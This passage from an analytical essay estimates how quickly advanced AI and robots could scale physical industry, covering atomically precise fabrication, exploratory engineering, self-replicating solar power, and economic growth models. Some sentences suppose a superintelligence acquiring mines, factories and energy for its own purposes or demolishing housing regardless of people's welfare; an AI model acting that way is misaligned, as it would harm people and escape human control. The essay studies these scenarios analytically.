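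A larger difference in bond strength predicted the result more reliably. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to remove silicon atoms instead of adding carbon. The team replaced the germanium with carbon, which made the tool's bond about 0.3 electron volts stronger than the chip's. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts. They also tried the original tool on bare silicon, where it left its carbon behind only 54% of the time. Cowie's team did better because they had covered the silicon with hydrogen and exposed only the atoms they wanted to react.

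So Smalley was wrong that such chemistry needs a liquid, but researchers have still demonstrated only a few reactions. The company has not published the same work on diamond, and its main experiments took place at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. The process also needs to become far more reliable. At a 93% success rate per step, a hundred steps in a row would succeed about once in 1,400 tries. A machine of a billion atoms would take 500 million steps, so errors would have to be very rare or repairable. Blue and colleagues made a start on repairs by picking up stray silicon atoms.

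### One at a time or trillions at once

Automation has made this work less tedious, but it is still slow. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that arranged 37 molecules into a honeycomb on copper. The AI learned by trial and error which currents, voltages and speeds move a molecule without damaging the microscope's tip, although a person still had to repair the tip occasionally. The honeycomb took about 900 moves over 25 hours, or one every 100 seconds. At that pace, a billion moves would take more than 3,000 years. Drexler's arms would be 100 million times faster.

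Biological molecules have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Trillions can assemble at once in a test tube, but they are floppy and mostly need water. In DNA origami, short strands of DNA fold a long strand into a chosen shape by binding to it in several places. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that researchers have progressed from fixed shapes to moving devices, but the structures are still fragile and hard to make in quantity.

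Protein design has advanced faster. The artificial proteins discussed earlier only had to stick to a target, but an enzyme has to hold other molecules in exactly the right position while they react, which is closer to what an assembler would do. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ИИ впервые спроектировал работающие ферменты с нуля*, reports that the best enzymes from the design program RFdiffusion2 were highly active without further improvement in the laboratory. David Baker's group had made weak enzymes from scratch with older software in 2008, though the headline calls the new ones the first working enzymes that AI designed from scratch. In October 2026, UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) announced a program that outperforms its predecessors. The University of Manchester's *Manchester helps validate AI protein design breakthrough* describes tests of AI-designed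 enzymes on a key step in making the HIV drug lenacapavir.

These advances make the start of the protein route more plausible. They help much less with the step from proteins to stiff machines, which nobody has demonstrated. titotal asks why a wobbly protein should hold a tool better than a precise microscope does. It probably wouldn't, but a factory needs enormous numbers of tool-holding arms, and proteins are much easier to make in quantity than microscopes.

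### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. An engineer uses known physics to design something nobody can build yet, leaving generous margins for uncertainty. According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), the aim is to find a lower bound on what future technology could do. The method does not predict when anyone will build the design or whether they will want to.

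Drexler's favourite precedent is the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 used a simple equation to show that rockets could reach space. When a rocket of mass *m* throws a little gas backwards at speed *v*, conservation of momentum means that it gains a speed of *v* times the mass of the gas divided by *m*. The rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so each kilogram of gas adds more speed than the last. Adding up all these gains gives

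speed gained = *v* × ln(mass at launch / mass at the end)

A low orbit requires a speed of about 7.8 kilometres per second. The rocket also loses roughly 1.6 to gravity and air resistance on the way up, so it needs about 9.4 in total.

The fuel sets an upper limit on *v*, because the gas can't carry more energy of motion than burning releases:

highest possible *v* = √(2 × energy per kilogram)

Hydrogen and oxygen release about 16 million joules per kilogram, which gives an exhaust speed of 5.7 kilometres per second, the figure Tsiolkovsky used. Gunpowder releases about 3 million joules per kilogram, which gives 2.4 kilometres per second. Real engines produce slower exhaust, and gunpowder falls especially far short because over half of it turns into solid particles instead of gas. The table uses typical values for real engines.

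| Fuel | Exhaust speed | Speed gained if 90% of the rocket is fuel | Launch mass per kilogram that reaches orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 0.8 km/s | 1.8 km/s | about 127,000 kg |
| Kerosene and oxygen | 3.3 km/s | 7.6 km/s | 17 kg |
| Hydrogen and oxygen | 4.4 km/s | 10.1 km/s | 8.5 kg |

The kilogram that reaches orbit includes the empty tanks and engines. Dropping empty stages on the way up saves most of that weight, so kerosene rockets reach orbit easily. But stages can't rescue gunpowder, which would need 127,000 kilograms at launch for each kilogram of cargo even if its casings weighed nothing. (Fourmilab credits Tsiolkovsky with a multistage design by 1903, but he published his main work on stages in 1929.)

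Tsiolkovsky's exhaust speed was about 30% too high, but his conclusion still held because hydrogen had enough margin. The conclusion about gunpowder does not extend to all solid fuels. Chemists later developed solids with exhaust speeds of around 2.5 kilometres per second, and rockets that burn only these have launched satellites. A calculation can show that one design works, but it can rule out only the materials its author considers. People also still had to develop pumps, cooling and guidance, and the first satellite did not reach orbit until 1957.

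Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 proposal for communications satellites is another success. Higher orbits take longer, and an orbit 35,800 kilometres above the equator takes exactly as long as one rotation of the Earth, so a satellite there stays above the same place. Three such satellites can cover nearly the whole world. Epoch AI notes that Clarke was about 19 years early. He got the orbit right but imagined space stations with resident crews, because he was writing two years before the transistor was invented.

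### Designs that came to nothing

Epoch AI admits that it chose these examples because they worked, and many others didn't. In 1895, Tsiolkovsky also imagined a tower as high as Clarke's satellites, but nobody has a material strong enough to build a practical version. The physicist Gerard O'Neill suggested in 1974 that a colony of 10,000 people could be in space by 1988. Drexler attended O'Neill's space-manufacturing conferences early in his career, according to The Space Review. Froman (1962), in *The Earth as a Man Controlled Space Ship*, proposed moving the whole planet with fusion engines.

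These designs are hard to count as successes or failures. Nobody has paid to build O'Neill's colony, but nobody has shown that it would fail either. Designs that people tried to build are more informative. Shockley's 1945 amplifier failed because of electrons trapped at the surface, and laser fusion needed about 2,000 times as much energy as Nuckolls had calculated. In both cases the designer used accepted physics but left out an effect that mattered.

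Tsiolkovsky's calculation was safer because it depended on little more than conservation of momentum and existing measurements of how much energy fuels release. *Nanosystems* relies on equally solid physics for shaking arms and swinging parts, but its factory also needs many different reactions and moving parts to work together. If a design has 100 independent parts and each has a 99% chance of being feasible, the whole design has only a 37% chance. A designer can improve the odds by finding several ways to make each part, and a fast mind could find far more of them than Drexler did. But the alternatives share some risks. All of them may fail if the simulations misjudge how tools let go of atoms.

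### How hard is the technology?

Forecasters have mostly neglected how hard particular technologies are. Epoch AI proposes picking one technology, stating what the AI can do and estimating how long the work would take. This amounts to exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, such as how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control. Epoch AI's example is a probe that lands in another star system, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onwards. Economic growth is a poor substitute for such estimates, because an economy a hundred times larger might or might not have nanofactories. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, so physical things can multiply quickly, but it's unclear what this implies for machines.

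Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can predict a superintelligence's ideas by starting with a billion AIs that only match the best human experts. If they could build a nanofactory within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. But a failure by the expert-level AIs wouldn't show that smarter ones would fail.

We might estimate how long molecular manufacturing would take to develop by looking at how fast machines can place molecules. Going from one placement every 100 seconds to a million a second takes about 27 doublings. If each doubling required a new generation of machines that took a year to build and test, this would take 27 years, even if the AI designed each one instantly. At a month per generation, it would take just over two years. The figure of 27 generations is only an illustration, since some improvements would surely be much larger than a doubling, and adding more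 arms would also help. But the estimate depends far more on how long each generation takes to build and test than on how fast the AI thinks.

CBN's record suggests that the reactions themselves need not take long. Even at an hour each, the 351 attempts in the table would have taken about two weeks, but the company worked for around 18 years before reporting them. Much of that time went into inventing tools, building microscopes and learning to prepare surfaces. Better design could have shortened this work, perhaps by a lot, but people would still have had to make the molecules and equipment and get them to work.

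Damon Binder's study of a solar power system that robots could build is the only public analysis Epoch AI could think of that combines a concrete engineering design with assumptions about advanced AI.

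## Building an energy supply with robots: how fast industry could copy itself

Even an AI that knew everything about solar cells would need materials, factories and labour to generate electricity. So far people have provided all three. In 2026 Damon Binder, a physicist at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast robots could provide them instead. He assumed no new science in most of his calculations, so they show how fast this could happen through automation alone.

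### Where AI gets its electricity now

People build AI's data centres and run the power stations that supply them. A server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first part of Binder's series. The largest AI data centres now need about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor. That is enough for roughly 80,000 such servers, minus the power used for cooling. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

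Getting power to a new data centre or factory often takes longer than building it. In 2024 the company xAI took 122 days to fit out its first large data centre in an old Memphis factory, but it had to bring in gas turbines on trailers because the local grid could not yet supply enough power. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection about five years earlier. By 2025, makers of large gas turbines had already sold most of their output for the next several years.

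The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves backlogs of turbine orders out of its growth estimates, because they show how many customers are waiting, not how long a turbine takes to make. This is reasonable once robots can build more turbine factories, but less so for the first few years, when the only turbine factories are the ones people have already built.

### Why payback time limits growth

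Energy payback time is how long an energy system must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days.

If all of a system's energy goes into building more of the same system, then at best

growth rate = 1 / payback time

doubling time = 0.693 × payback time

A ten-day payback therefore allows doubling in about seven days rather than ten, because new panels start to contribute before the old ones have returned the energy used to make them. This is the fastest possible growth, since it assumes that energy is the only limit.

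Large solar farms today take about a year to generate the energy used to build them, so if all their output went into building more farms, they could double every eight months at best. A faster mind could shorten that time only by changing the farm's design or how it is made, and thermodynamics limits the possible savings. Separating iron from the oxygen in its ore takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the method. The best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum for their processes, and decades of effort have barely improved on that. A designer can save much more energy by using less material.

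### A solar farm as thin as paper

Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. If the energy supply doubles every few weeks, a panel that lasts one year can replace itself many times over. Binder therefore designed a solar power system in which every part lasts only one year.

The panel is a plastic film about as thick and heavy as office paper, which robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, the crystals that Miyasaka's group first tried in a solar cell in 2009. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Sunlight at a good site averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The film would turn a quarter of that into electricity and lose a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and wiring, leaving an average of 40 watts per square metre.

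The system also needs cables, voltage converters and usually a power line. Iron–air batteries supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They waste almost half the energy, but obtaining iron ore takes very little energy.

One version of the design sends its power 1,000 kilometres. The table shows the energy needed to build it, in megajoules (MJ) per watt of average supply. Each watt yields 0.0864 MJ a day.

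| Part | Energy to build it | Days to pay back |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 MJ | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.572 MJ | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.174 MJ | 2.0 |
| Whole system | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 |

A solar cell that took no energy to make would cut the payback time only from 10.4 days to 8.6. A superintelligence would gain more by putting its factories next to the panels, which would cut the payback time to 4.3 days. If every material took only the thermodynamic minimum energy to produce, the payback time for the 1,000-kilometre system would still be 3.4 days.

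### Counting the factories

An energy payback time of 10.4 days would allow the energy supply to double in about seven days, but only if building the factories that make the parts took no energy. In a slowly growing economy, that energy is almost negligible because it is spread over decades of output. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, most smelters are only a few weeks old and have produced very little, so the energy used to build them adds much more to each tonne of metal.

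The aluminium smelting cell in the design takes 2.6 million megajoules to build. The aluminium it makes in a year takes 62 million megajoules to produce. The cell therefore has to run for about 15.5 days before as much energy has gone into its aluminium as went into the cell itself. If this breakeven time is *B* days and the economy grows at a rate of *λ* per day, the cell raises the energy cost of each kilogram of aluminium by a factor of

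1 + *λB*

Adding up the same correction for all 36 processes in the design gives

payback time = 10.4 + 154*λ* days

The growth rate is one divided by the payback time, so

154*λ*² + 10.4*λ* = 1

The solution is *λ* = 0.054 per day. The payback time is then 18.7 days and the system doubles in about 13.

Delays lengthen the doubling time a little more. Each unit of energy that goes into a part *τ* days before the part starts work counts as *e*^(*λτ*) units, because the system could have used that energy to grow in the meantime. Refining copper takes about a week, so the energy used at the start of refining counts as roughly a third more. A panel that robots install at sunset produces nothing until morning. These delays and the time needed to build factories raise the doubling time to 16 days.

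| Design | Payback without factories | Doubling with factories | Doubling with delays too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used on the spot, no batteries | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Used on the spot, with batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Sent 1,000 km, no batteries | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Sent 1,000 km, with batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Batteries help over long distances because a line without them has to carry the whole midday peak, which takes about 2.5 times as much metal.

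A system that started with one gigawatt and doubled every 16 days would match the world's present energy use, about 18,000 gigawatts, in a little over seven months. The film would by then cover about as much land as Texas.

### What the design takes for granted

This is exploratory engineering, like Drexler's factory, but with much more familiar parts. Nobody has built the system. Binder developed it with help from Claude, which also estimated the size of the factories. Most of them are lighter than today's equivalents, some several times lighter. If they were as heavy as today's, the doubling time of the 1,000-kilometre system would rise from 13 days to 32, so fast doubling does not depend on very optimistic estimates of factory weight.

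This depends on having as many robots as the work requires. Factories must also learn to make two-layer perovskite film in enormous quantities. The one-year lifetime makes this easier, because researchers can test a panel outdoors over its whole life in a year. If the film were 19% efficient, about as good as the best large perovskite modules now, instead of 25%, the payback time would rise by only about half a day. The batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but so far researchers have shown only that it lasts for hundreds of hours.

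Transport could matter more, because the 16-day calculation assumes that materials spend no time travelling between factories. Even with delays of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time is still about a month or less for all four designs.

The largest assumption is that nothing else grows more slowly than energy. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have long supply chains, and their growth rates are much harder to work out from basic physics. The 16 days are therefore a limit on how fast industry could grow, not a forecast.

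### How fast could a whole economy copy itself?

For the other industries, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses input–output tables, which show what every industry buys from every other. The American government compiles them from surveys of businesses that it runs every five years. One entry might give the electricity needed to make a dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and machines. The latest detailed set covers about 400 industries in 2017.

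Factories today need workers, and nobody can manufacture those. If robots did all the work, the economy could put its whole output into more factories and more robots. John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. For an economy with a single product,

growth rate = (1 − goods used up − wear) / capital

where each quantity is per dollar of yearly output. Suppose that a dollar of output uses up 50 cents' worth of goods, wears out 10 cents' worth of machinery and requires 70 cents' worth of buildings and machines. The remaining 40 cents can go into new capital. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.57 a year and doubles in about 15 months.

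With 400 industries, the calculation also finds the mix that grows fastest. The next table gives results from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, assuming American production methods from 2017 and factories running day and night, as in wartime. Each row adds one more cost.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
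| Mining and fuel become more expensive | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Robots make little difference because they pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labour worth $30 an hour, would earn back its price in six weeks.

Input–output tables have a good record in ordinary conditions. In 1945 their inventor, Wassily Leontief, used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was within a couple of percentage points. But in an economy built for maximum growth, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with about 1% today, and the tables don't show whether today's methods would still work as well at that scale.

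The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that machines able to build more machines would raise economic growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up growth further, but might not have such a large effect unless production were automated too. If they are right, a superintelligence that could only think would affect the economy much less than ordinary AI with robots.

### Faster with old methods

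Today's factories are designed for expensive workers and cheap loans. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast robots could grow the economy by using other methods that people have already tried. Robots would need no offices. They could build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a machine that lasts 30 years is wasteful in an economy that doubles every year. They might prefer steel mills like those of 1947, which needed more workers but less machinery than modern ones. These changes would shorten the economy's doubling time to between four and eight months.

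Beyond that, delays start to matter more than efficiency. If capital could grow at a rate of *k* without delays, and new capital takes *τ* years to start working, the actual growth rate *λ* satisfies

*λ* = *k e*^(−*λτ*)

With a six-month delay and a *k* of 2 per year, growth is 1.13 per year. Doubling *k* to 4 raises it only to 1.71. A clever designer who made every factory twice as productive would therefore speed up growth by about half, and doubling productivity again would speed it up by a smaller percentage.

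An engineer who commented on the study suggested making everything smaller. Many industrial processes run five times faster at a fifth of the size, and he estimated that a miniature machine shop could copy itself in about five weeks. Drexler's molecular arms are so fast for the same reason. The engineer named ovens and electric motors as exceptions to this scaling.

### The slow start

An economy can't begin with the ideal mix of industries. Most American industry makes goods and services for people, and the country has few factories that make machine tools or robots. Binder estimates that if AI able to do all human work arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot numbers would grow from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

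Electricity output is slow to double because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Machinery output is small compared with what rapid growth requires, so it can double within months. Running existing factories day and night, with no construction delays, would cut the first doubling of electricity to about 2.4 years. Adding half-year construction delays and reinvesting only half of the economy's output would bring it back up to 4.3 years.

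Tearing down shops and houses for parts would save a few months at most. People use most of those buildings, and a house contains little that a factory needs. An AI that didn't care about people's living standards could tear down more buildings, but the houses would still provide few useful parts.

### Forethought's three stages

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects growth to speed up in three stages. It describes them in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which it calls a rough research note.

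In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches through cameras and microphones, tells each worker what to do next, and reorganises whole firms. Forethought guesses that better workers would double output, better management would triple it, and moving office workers to manual jobs would double it again, for a total increase of about tenfold. An AI could start this stage without robots, but it would need people willing to follow its instructions.

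In the second stage, robots build robot factories. Forethought estimates that robot numbers would at first double about once a year. It bases this partly on American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (misprinted as billions in Forethought's note). At that rate, factories could replace themselves in about two years. Superhuman management might make this two to four times faster.

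Practice then makes robots cheaper. Forethought expects robot numbers to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in robot numbers, and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The total stays under six years however many doublings follow, so growth would reach its physical limit within that time.

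The third stage is molecular manufacturing, which the note calls nanotechnology and a later Forethought interview, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, calls atomically precise manufacturing. Forethought expects machines to double in number in days or weeks at the fastest, as fruit flies and rats can. These animals reproduce without building anything like a power station, so their doubling times are weak evidence about industry.

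The solar design needs no nanotechnology and would double about as fast as Forethought's third stage, but it covers only energy. Molecular machines might not improve on it much if they still had to store power overnight and send it across a continent. If they used the power where they collected it, the supply might double in several days.

### Would people adopt it quickly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will transform the economy over decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing an AI method, turning it into a product, and getting people and organisations to use it, each of which has its own speed limit. Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most American manufacturers saw large gains only in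 the 1920s, after they had redesigned their plants around the motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that self-improving AI would not remove these limits, because many lie outside the AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeat in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will set the pace. However, Narayanan (2026) allows in *What will be left for us to work on?* that a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement could make the normal-technology framework stop working.

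Binder replies that slow adoption would only delay rapid growth. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or railways, which needed roads and track. Robots could also build new factories with the right layout from the start, avoiding much of the rebuilding that slowed the adoption of electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on people making the decisions. An AI with its own mines, factories and robots would not have to persuade a manager to use them. But it would have to get its first robots, land and machine tools from people, and until it had them, it could move only as fast as those people did.

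### What if robots can't do every job?

Suppose one task in 20 still needs a human. Binder points out that workers freed from the other 19 tasks could all move to that one, so output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. Amdahl's law gives the same limit when 95% of the work is automated. He thinks people would probably have found a way to automate the remaining tasks by then. If they had not, growth would slow sharply after output had doubled a little more than four times.

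Physical work may be the hardest part to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) starts from the observation that mathematics is easier for computers than moving around and handling objects. In its numerical example, physical work takes ten million times as much computing as mental work. AI takes over the mental work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92 years.

The 92-year estimate depends heavily on assuming that computing power grows about 22% a year. Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and spending imply that it nearly quadruples each year, which would cut the estimate to about 14 years. The ten-million-fold gap also looks too large, because a human brain does both kinds of work. Binder notes that robots can already fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. These tasks are much simpler than running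 a smelter, but they suggest that the remaining difficulty is not mainly a shortage of computing power.

### Could governments stop it?

Governments could ban robot factories or take years to approve them. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but thinks a complete stop would be very hard to maintain, because any country that allowed the factories would soon be much richer and better armed than its rivals. If output doubled every year, a country two years ahead of a rival would produce four times as much.

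This is a good argument against expecting every country to hold back forever. It is weaker for the next few years, when only a few countries can make advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The fastest growth estimates also assume no permitting delays.

### Metals, oil and chips

Raw materials would probably not stop growth early on. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in metal prices would have little effect. But building enough capital to make the economy four times larger would use up most of the remaining oil reserves, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to solar power and batteries at their expected 2030 costs would lengthen the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, not counting construction delays.

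The one-year solar system would also run short of some materials. At about 100,000 gigawatts, five or six times the world's present energy use, it would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, which its perovskite layers contain. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and other perovskites need no caesium. Tin would run short at around a million gigawatts, and copper would start to run short only once panels covered most of the world's land.

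It is harder to judge how fast chip production could grow. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter argued that the most advanced chips could be the main bottleneck, because the industry is extremely complex and new factories take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, so it could build many chip factories at once, but he said he had not studied the question in detail. Another commenter suggested that older kinds of chip would be much easier to make in large numbers, which would help with motors and power converters more than with running the AI.

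One participant suggested that demand for these goods might run out, since people don't want a new car every other day. Another replied that automated factories can keep expanding without customers, and that an arms race could absorb any amount of output. A superintelligence that wanted energy for its own purposes would not need customers either.

### Possible, but how likely?

Vasco Grilo shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, on a discussion forum. He commented that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This is a fair criticism, because the calculations assume that the hardest step, developing AI and robots that can do all the work people do, has already happened. *The AI Industrial Explosion* accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right to doubt that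 such AI and robots will exist, but treats this as a question about technology and not economics.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, considered nine arguments that economic growth would not speed up about tenfold, including ones based on regulation and production bottlenecks. They found most of them inconclusive and thought such growth was plausible, but that no one should be very confident of it.

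Uncertainty about how long the start takes also matters more than the exact doubling time. Suppose a superintelligence needed four years to get enough robots and build the first gigawatt of one-year panels, with the factories to make more. If capacity then doubled every 16 days, it would match the world's present energy use about seven months later. A better design that doubled every eight days would shorten the total of more than four and a half years by less than four months.
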